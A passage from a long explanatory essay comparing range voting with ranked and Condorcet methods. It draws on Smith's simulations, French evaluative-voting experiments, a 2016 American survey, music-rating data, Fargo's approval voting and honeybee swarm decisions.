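The lower bound for lotteries comes from dividing the voters into √*m* equal groups, each with a different favourite. With 100 candidates there are ten groups, and at least one group's favourite has no more than a 10% chance of winning. If that group cares only about its favourite while everyone else is indifferent, that favourite is the utilitarian winner, but the lottery will usually elect someone else.

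Range voting can also elect a candidate with much less total utility than the utilitarian winner if voters normalise their scores, so these bounds don't show that it would avoid the problem. Suppose 51 voters have utilities of 0.34 for A and 0.33 for each of B and C, while 50 voters have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Normalising, like ranking, removes the information that the first group cares much less about the result. Each group gives its favourite 10 and the other two candidates 0, so A wins by 510 to 500, even though B's total utility is nearly four times A's.

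### Why good averages and bad guarantees are compatible

The theorems about averages and the bounds on distortion use the same rankings but make different assumptions about how voters' utilities vary together. In the 55/45 election, suppose each voter's score for B is independent of everyone else's and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. B's total then averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 29, so A's total of 550 is higher about 96% of the time. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, B's total would have to be 17 standard deviations above its average to overtake A's, so electing A from the rankings would be practically certain to be right.

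Distortion assumes the least favourable utilities for whichever winner the method chooses, so all the voters can undervalue or overvalue B together. Voters are unlikely to agree completely, but their scores are also unlikely to be fully independent, because they see the same debates and a competent compromise candidate may impress nearly all of them. In the actual 55/45 election, B's average score is 8.45, which independent scores would almost never produce.

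Rankings can reveal a shared opinion if there are enough other candidates for comparison. Suppose D joins the 55/45 election and everybody scores D at 5. The 55 now rank the candidates A, B, D, C, and the 45 rank them C, B, D, A. The Borda totals are A 165, B 200, C 135 and D 100, so B wins because the rankings now show that every voter considers B better than a mediocre candidate.

Parties could exploit the same effect by nominating inferior copies of their own candidate. *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems* (Smith, 2009) gives an example in which 51 voters prefer Mush to Bore and 49 prefer Bore to Mush. If Bore's party adds two slightly worse copies of Bore, Bore beats Mush in the Borda count by 249 to 153. A candidate's rank is good evidence of utility only if the lower-ranked candidates were not chosen to inflate it.

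### Range voting against the best ranked method

Smith's simulations compared range voting only with existing methods. Smith (2008), in *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting*, looked for the best possible ranked method. In principle, one could simulate elections forever and record each candidate's average utility for every possible collection of rankings. The best ranked method would look up the voters' rankings in this table and elect the candidate with the highest average. In a simple enough model, one can calculate the averages mathematically instead of simulating elections.

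Smith's model draws each voter's utility for each candidate independently from a bell curve. With three candidates and honest voters, Borda is again the best of the ranked methods.

Drawing a voter's preferences among three candidates as an arrow in a plane shows how much the different ballots leave out. Two numbers are enough to describe those preferences, because adding the same amount to all three of her utilities doesn't change them. The arrow's direction shows her relative preferences, and its length shows how much the election matters to her. In this model, every direction is equally likely, and length is independent of direction.

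An honest score ballot gives the arrow's direction exactly but not its length. A plurality ballot narrows the direction to one of three 120-degree sectors. A ranking narrows it to one of six 60-degree sectors, and so does an approval ballot, though its sectors are turned by 30 degrees. This explains why honest approval voting and Borda have exactly the same regret, a coincidence that astonished Smith.

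| Three candidates, many voters | Wrong winner, honest | VSE, honest | VSE, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 22.4% | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| Approval | 25.9% | 84.6% | 78.0% |
| Borda | 25.9% | 84.6% | 53.2% |
| Plurality | 34.0% | 73.3% | 53.2% |

The VSE figures are converted from Smith's regret figures. Using scores instead of rankings raises VSE by four points, but score ballots don't show how strong each voter's preferences are overall, and losing that information lowers VSE by more than eleven points. In this model, then, what a score ballot leaves out about strength of preference matters more than what it adds to a ranking.

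Smith also found that range voting isn't quite the best use of score ballots, because it gives slightly too little weight to voters who place their second choice halfway between the other two. Correcting this improves the result, but the 92% efficiency listed in Smith's table can't be right, because it relies on a correlation between the candidates' totals that would occur only if every voter scored the middle candidate level with the best or the worst. If ballots don't show the arrows' lengths, the highest possible efficiency in this model is √π/2, or 88.62%, and ordinary range voting already reaches 88.55%.

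With four candidates, honest range voting fails to elect the utilitarian winner in 22.5% of elections, compared with 27.8% for the best ranked method and 27.9% for Borda. In Smith's calculations, honest range voting does better than the best ranked method with up to 31 candidates.

The strategic column has the same weakness as Smith's earlier simulations, because it assumes that two random candidates are the frontrunners. Smith also plotted mixtures of honest and strategic voters, and with three candidates range voting did better than Borda at every mixture. But the model exaggerates the power of strategic voters because it gives all candidates the same expected popularity, while real candidates usually differ much more. Honest totals among a million voters therefore differ by only about a thousand votes. If 1% of the voters are strategic, their 10,000 votes overwhelm that difference, and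 plurality does as badly as if everyone were strategic.

### When Condorcet methods do better

Smith's 2009 lecture includes a model in which range voting does worse than Condorcet methods. Voters and candidates have positions on several issues, and each voter's utility for a candidate depends on the straight-line distance between them. Voters are spread equally densely in every direction around a centre. Smith finds that with honest voters, as the electorate grows, a Condorcet winner almost certainly exists and is also the utilitarian winner, while range voting sometimes elects somebody else.

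The symmetry of the cloud explains why Condorcet methods do so well. In a contest between two candidates, a line halfway between them separates the voters closer to one from those closer to the other. Any line through the centre of the cloud divides the voters equally, so the candidate closer to the centre gets a majority. Being closer to the centre also gives that candidate the greater total utility. The symmetric cloud therefore meets Pivato's condition for majorities and total utility to agree.

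Range voting can fail to elect the utilitarian winner because of normalisation. Suppose 100 voters differ on a single issue, with 45 at −2, 10 at 0 and 45 at +2. Candidate P is at −1, Q at +2 and R at +8. Each voter loses one unit of utility for each unit of distance from the winning candidate.

| Voters | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
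| 45 at −2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 10 at 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 45 at +2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **190** | 200 | 800 | 775 | **836** | 0 |

P has the smallest total distance and beats Q by 55 to 45, so P is both the utilitarian winner and the Condorcet winner, but range voting elects Q. The voters on the left and the right care equally about the choice between P and Q, since each would gain 3 units if their preferred candidate won. But the voters on the right are closer to R, the worst result, so their utilities span a smaller range. When voters stretch their utilities to fill the scale, 3 units become 5 points for those on the right and only 3.3 points for those on the left.

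Normalisation does less harm in Smith's model with normal utilities, because strong and weak feelings are spread evenly among supporters of every candidate. In the spatial model, a voter's position determines both which candidate she prefers and how much she has at stake, so the errors from normalisation may not cancel out, as in the harbour election.

A different model of issues favours range voting as strongly as the spatial model favours Condorcet methods. Suppose there are several yes-or-no issues and a candidate for every combination of positions. Each voter's utility for a candidate is the number of issues on which they agree. Every voter has one candidate who agrees with them completely and one who agrees on nothing, so all voters have the same range of utilities. Normalising their scores therefore rescales everyone's utilities equally, and honest range voting always elects the utilitarian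 winner. Smith constructed electorates in which Borda and Condorcet methods elect the candidate who takes the minority position on every issue.

The Condorcet result depends on the exact form of the spatial model. Smith reports that range voting can do better than Condorcet methods, and usually does, if distances are added up issue by issue instead of measured in a straight line, if utility comes from multiplying positions as in the earlier simulations, or if the distribution of voters is even slightly asymmetric. But a slight asymmetry needn't make Condorcet methods much worse. A majority will then usually pick the wrong one of two candidates only if they are almost equally far from the centre, in which case little utility is lost.

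## Evidence from real ballots, surveys and honeybee swarms

The simulations relied on assumptions about how people would fill in a score ballot, but researchers can also observe people filling one in. Most of this evidence comes from France, where economists have asked people who had just voted for president to vote again under other rules. *Framed Field Experiments* (2010) dates the series to 2002, when an experiment with 5,000 voters tested approval voting.

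### The French experiments

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment held during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. The researchers invited all 4,319 people who came to vote at five polling stations in three towns, and 2,340 took part. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot. The score ballot used a scale of 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to +1 in Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg, the last being the scale French schools use for marks.

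The volunteers were well to the left of the national electorate. About 41% of those who disclosed their official vote had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, who won 29% nationally. The researchers therefore kept only the 1,294 ballots with a usable answer about the official vote and weighted them to match the national result. In Strasbourg, this meant counting each ballot from a supporter of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen 4.67 times, so a small number of people represent a large part of the electorate.

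The table gives the weighted rankings of the six leading candidates out of ten.

| Candidate | Official first round | Approval | 0 to 2 | −1 to +1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Score ballots hurt Le Pen and the sitting president, Nicolas Sarkozy. They helped the centrist François Bayrou, the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the Green candidate Eva Joly, who won 2% of the official vote although 27% of voters approved of her. Baujard and colleagues call Bayrou "inclusive" and Le Pen and Sarkozy "exclusive", meaning that some voters like them a lot and most others reject them. Only 12% of the people who had not voted for Le Pen approved of her, compared with 33% for Bayrou.

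Advocates of range voting want it to help candidates with broad support. The official first round only selects two finalists, so the final result is a fairer comparison than the first-round ranking. Hollande won the election, and he also came first under every version of the score ballot. If Bayrou was the Condorcet winner, as the researchers presume, range voting would have failed to elect him, just as the official system did.

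### Few extreme ballots, and many without a top score

In a large election, a strategic voter should use only the top and bottom scores. Few of the French participants did so. On the 0–20 scale, 42% of all scores were 0 (including blanks), only 3% were 20, and more than half were in between.

Voters did not need all 21 scores. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) found that about two thirds of the scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and they suggest that nine levels would suit most voters better. On almost 9% of the Strasbourg ballots, the voter scored a candidate she had not approved above one she had approved. With three scores, fewer than 4% of voters contradicted themselves this way. The extra levels also made little difference overall. When the researchers merged the 21 scores into three equal bands, the shares in the bottom, middle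 and top bands were 60%, 23% and 17%, almost exactly as on the 0–2 scale.

The 2012 design had a weakness, because each town used a different scale. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, corrected this at the 2017 presidential election by giving out different ballots at random within the same polling stations. They collected 661 usable ballots in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, and 1,016 in Strasbourg. The Hérouville ballots show what happens when a scale gets longer:

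| | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with only top and bottom scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| The same, counting only the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Voters who used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The first two rows support range voting, since exaggeration was rare. The third does not fit the usual model of an honest voter, who gives her favourite the top score. On the 0–5 scale, about a third of voters did not do this. Nearly everybody gave some candidate the lowest score, but these voters did not use the highest and so gave up some of their influence.

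Baujard and colleagues regard this as a reason to avoid long scales, because it gives otherwise equal voters unequal influence. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that promotes range voting, describes it more kindly as "abstaining just a bit". A utilitarian's verdict should depend on why these voters held back, which can't be determined from the ballots. If they cared less about the election than other people did, their low scores reflected how much was at stake for them, which normalised ballots leave out. If they were only strict graders, they lost influence for no good reason.

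### What a minus sign does

In 2012, voters scored candidates differently on a scale of −1, 0 and +1 than on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, even though adding a constant to every score cannot change the winner. Louvigny used the first scale and Saint-Étienne the second. The Louvigny scores averaged 0.82 after the researchers added 1 to each, against 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. Part of the gap came from blanks, which counted as 0 in both places. That was the middle score in Louvigny but the lowest in Saint-Étienne. But several candidates also got the top score more often in Louvigny, which blanks can't explain.

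In 2017 the team counted a blank as the lowest score on every ballot, and told voters so. The effect shrank but did not disappear. On the three-score ballots in Strasbourg, the little-known Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 out of 2 when the scale had no negative score and 0.37 when it had one. Le Pen's average changed little, from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters who rejected Le Pen gave her the lowest score whatever its label, but many were unwilling to give a negative score to somebody they knew nothing about.

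This counts against Hillinger's preferred scale of +1, 0 and −1, which favours obscure candidates over well-known ones whom many people dislike. The obscure candidates stayed far behind in both years, so the effect changed the lower rankings more than it changed who came first. Among the Strasbourg volunteers, however, the lead passed from Mélenchon to the Socialist Benoît Hamon when the three-score ballot included a negative score. That may have been chance, since there were only about 250 ballots of each kind, and it did not happen on the four-score ballots.

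Lengthening the scale without adding negative scores had weaker effects. The main candidates' averages, as a share of the maximum, stayed about the same. Jean Lassalle, another little-known candidate, rose from 5% under approval voting to 12% on the 0–5 scale, because some people who would not approve of him gave him a point or two.

### An American survey and other experiments

Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed a survey of 2,347 Americans in the last days of the 2016 presidential campaign. Respondents voted by plurality, approval, instant-runoff and range voting, with scores from 0 to 5. Half of them chose among the four main nominees, and the other half among nine candidates, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who had lost their parties' primaries. The leading four of the nine did as follows:

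| Candidate | Plurality | Approval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | **31.4%** | **39.8%** | 2.32 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | **2.72** |
| Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 |

Clinton and Sanders were effectively tied under approval voting. Under instant-runoff voting, Sanders finished third and Clinton beat Trump 54% to 46%.

The survey also asked how much respondents honestly wanted each candidate elected, regardless of the candidate's chances. Sanders also had the highest average on this question, and would have beaten every rival head to head. If these answers are treated as utilities, range voting elected the utilitarian winner, and plurality and instant-runoff voting did not. Respondents exaggerated a little on the range ballot, where Sanders's average was 0.37 points higher than in the honest assessments and Cruz's was 0.40 higher. Some of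 the difference may be due to wording, because 0 meant "Worse" on the ballot and "Do not want this person elected" in the other question.

Comparing the two lists of candidates also tests whether voters normalise. If voters normalised fully, many of Sanders's supporters would have given Clinton a higher score when he was not on the list. But her average score was 2.33 with four candidates and 2.32 with nine, while her approval rate was 50% with four and 40% with nine. These respondents seem to have treated the range scale as roughly absolute, so a losing candidate's withdrawal might change fewer results than the 55/45 election suggests.

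Sanders's victory in the survey is weaker evidence about who would have won the presidency than about how the type of ballot affects results. He had not faced months of attacks as a nominee, and the campaign would have been different under another voting method. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed the survey.

Researchers have run similar studies in other countries. Darmann and colleagues used an exit poll at the 2015 election in the Austrian state of Styria to distinguish polarising parties from broadly acceptable ones, much as the French team did with candidates. Earlier experiments in Benin and Germany tested approval voting.

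### What votes without consequences can show

All these participants knew that their ballots would not elect anyone. The experiments are still good evidence that voters understood score ballots, that labels changed the scores they gave, and that candidates whom many people liked as a second or third choice gained support that a single vote does not record.

These studies are poor evidence about how many voters would exaggerate. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, because parties and the media would explain how to do it. In the American survey, only about 5% of respondents choosing among nine candidates named someone other than their honest favourite under plurality. But support for third parties normally falls between the polls and election day, possibly because people fear wasting their votes, so a survey probably also misses some of the strategic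 voting that happens in a real election.

Estimates of exaggeration also differ widely. Smith (2007) says in *Ants, Bees, and Computers agree Range Voting is best single-winner system* that, based on an exit poll, an even mixture of honest and strategic voters seems a decent approximation. The French ballots suggest far less strategic voting.

But one ballot almost never decides a large binding election either, so a person who uses an experimental ballot to express an opinion might use a real one the same way. In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2016) compared the 2012 participants with laboratory subjects and found behaviour that contradicts strict rationality in both groups. A wish to express oneself may explain this behaviour at a polling station, but the researchers could not explain it in the laboratory.

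### Ratings of politicians and musicians

Ratings that people give for other purposes avoid some of these problems, because the raters aren't trying to win an election. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used "feeling thermometer" scores from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984 as utilities. Approval voting and a Condorcet method elected candidates with very similar average utility, while honest plurality voting did significantly worse. The comparison did not include range voting, but like the German surveys, it suggests that utilitarians gain much more by abandoning plurality than by choosing carefully among the better methods.

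Hansen's *The Random Pairs Voting Rule* used ratings of musical artists, from 0 to 100, by users of Yahoo's music service. Users had a reason to rate honestly because accurate ratings brought them better recommendations. Hansen built 61,566 elections, each with seven artists and at least 60,000 voters who had rated all seven. All but 70 elections had a Condorcet winner. The table shows how often each method elected the Condorcet winner.

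| Method | All elections | At least 70,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Two votes per voter | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Range voting | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Borda | 81.5% | 77.2% |

Neither range voting nor Borda has a clear lead, because their order switches in the larger elections. The number of elections makes the results look more precise than they are, because Hansen drew the artists from the 500 with the most ratings, so many elections must share artists and voters. Ties also complicate the comparison, since nearly 30% of the ratings were 0, about 24% were 90 and 12% were 100. Hansen broke ties between a user's ratings at random for plurality and Borda but kept them for range voting.

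Range voting always elected the artist with the highest total rating. If the ratings can be treated as utilities, the artist the majority preferred did not have the highest total utility in more than a fifth of these elections.

### Score ballots in public elections

Baujard and colleagues knew of no official election that used range or approval voting when they wrote up the 2012 experiment. Some systems have elements of range voting. In Latvia, for example, voters can mark a plus beside any candidate on their chosen party's list, cross the name out or leave it alone, which amounts to three scores.

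Two American cities have since adopted approval voting. Fargo, North Dakota, did so by ballot initiative in 2018 for electing its mayor and four city commissioners, after candidates had won crowded races with small shares of the vote, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025). St. Louis followed in 2020.

Fargo used the method in three city elections. Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, reports that winners had received as little as 17% of the vote in 2018 and had about 45% support in 2024. The increase doesn't prove the later winners were more popular, because percentages rise when voters can mark more names. In the French experiment of 2012, for example, the ten candidates' approval rates added up to 258%.

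The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) then overruled the city by prohibiting both approval and ranked-choice voting. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025. Reform Fargo, the local campaign, called it "a ban on local control of elections" and said that more than 30,000 residents had voted for approval voting.

Voters have rejected other proposals. Lane County, Oregon, voted down STAR voting in 2018, and Eugene, its largest city, did so in 2024. In 2022, Seattle voters chose ranked-choice over approval voting for their primaries. These votes did not concern plain range voting, and none of these places has held a binding election in which researchers could count exaggerated scores.

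### How honeybees choose a nest

Smith also looks for evidence in honeybee swarms. Each spring, about half the bees in a hive leave with their queen, in a swarm of roughly 10,000, and must choose a new home. Smith estimates that honeybees have made this decision about 10¹⁶ times, and he argues that natural selection has led them to a method essentially equivalent to range voting.

In his account, at most about 5% of the swarm act as scouts. A scout inspects a possible site for around an hour, then returns and dances to show where it is. The better she thinks the site is, the longer and more vigorously she dances. Other scouts watch, inspect the site themselves, and come back to dance for it as long and as vigorously as they think it deserves. A bee that revisits the same site dances less each time and eventually stops. Most scouts inspect only one site, which Smith compares to leaving the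 other candidates blank.

Each site's supporters multiply at a rate that depends on the average amount of dancing per scout, so no bee has to add up the scores. Suppose site A starts with 4 supporters and gains 50% a round, while site B starts with 16 and gains 30%. B leads by 77 to 46 after six rounds, but A leads by 231 to 221 after ten. If the process runs long enough, the site with the highest average amount of dancing per scout wins, as the candidate with the highest average score does in range voting.

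The swarm cannot wait that long. It settles on a site once 10 to 20 scouts are there at the same time, which Smith likens to the quorum rule. He estimates that about 150 scouts have inspected the site by then. Stopping early favours sites that scouts discover early. In the example, if the first site to reach 100 supporters won, B would win in the seventh round, when A had only 68. Even so, Smith reports that swarms choose what entomologists consider the best site about 90% of the time. He finds a similar process in the ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, which has no dance but recruits nestmates faster to better sites.

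The bees' success is evidence that averaging many rough estimates works well when everybody wants the same thing. A dry, well-protected hollow is good for the whole colony, and since the queen produces almost all the offspring, a scout gains almost nothing by steering the swarm to a worse site. If every scout knew exactly how good each site was, they would all agree, and majority rule, the highest median and the greatest sum would all choose the same site. Scouts disagree because they make different mistakes, and averaging reduces the effect of those mistakes.

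The 55 voters and the 45 voters in the example election disagree because A is better for one group and much worse for the other, and more accurate information would not change that. The bees have never had to decide how much one individual's loss should count against another's gain, so their choices cannot support adding utilities across people with opposed interests. Natural selection also favours colonies that survive and reproduce, rather than the greatest total welfare of the scouts.

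Smith concedes that bees have little motive to vote dishonestly, but he argues that the motive was once stronger. Workers occasionally lay eggs, and other workers attack the layers and eat the eggs. He infers that this policing evolved when worker reproduction was much more common, so the bees' voting method evolved among voters with some reason to cheat. If so, the bees dealt with the conflict by destroying the rival eggs, which is not part of the voting method and has no acceptable counterpart in a human election.
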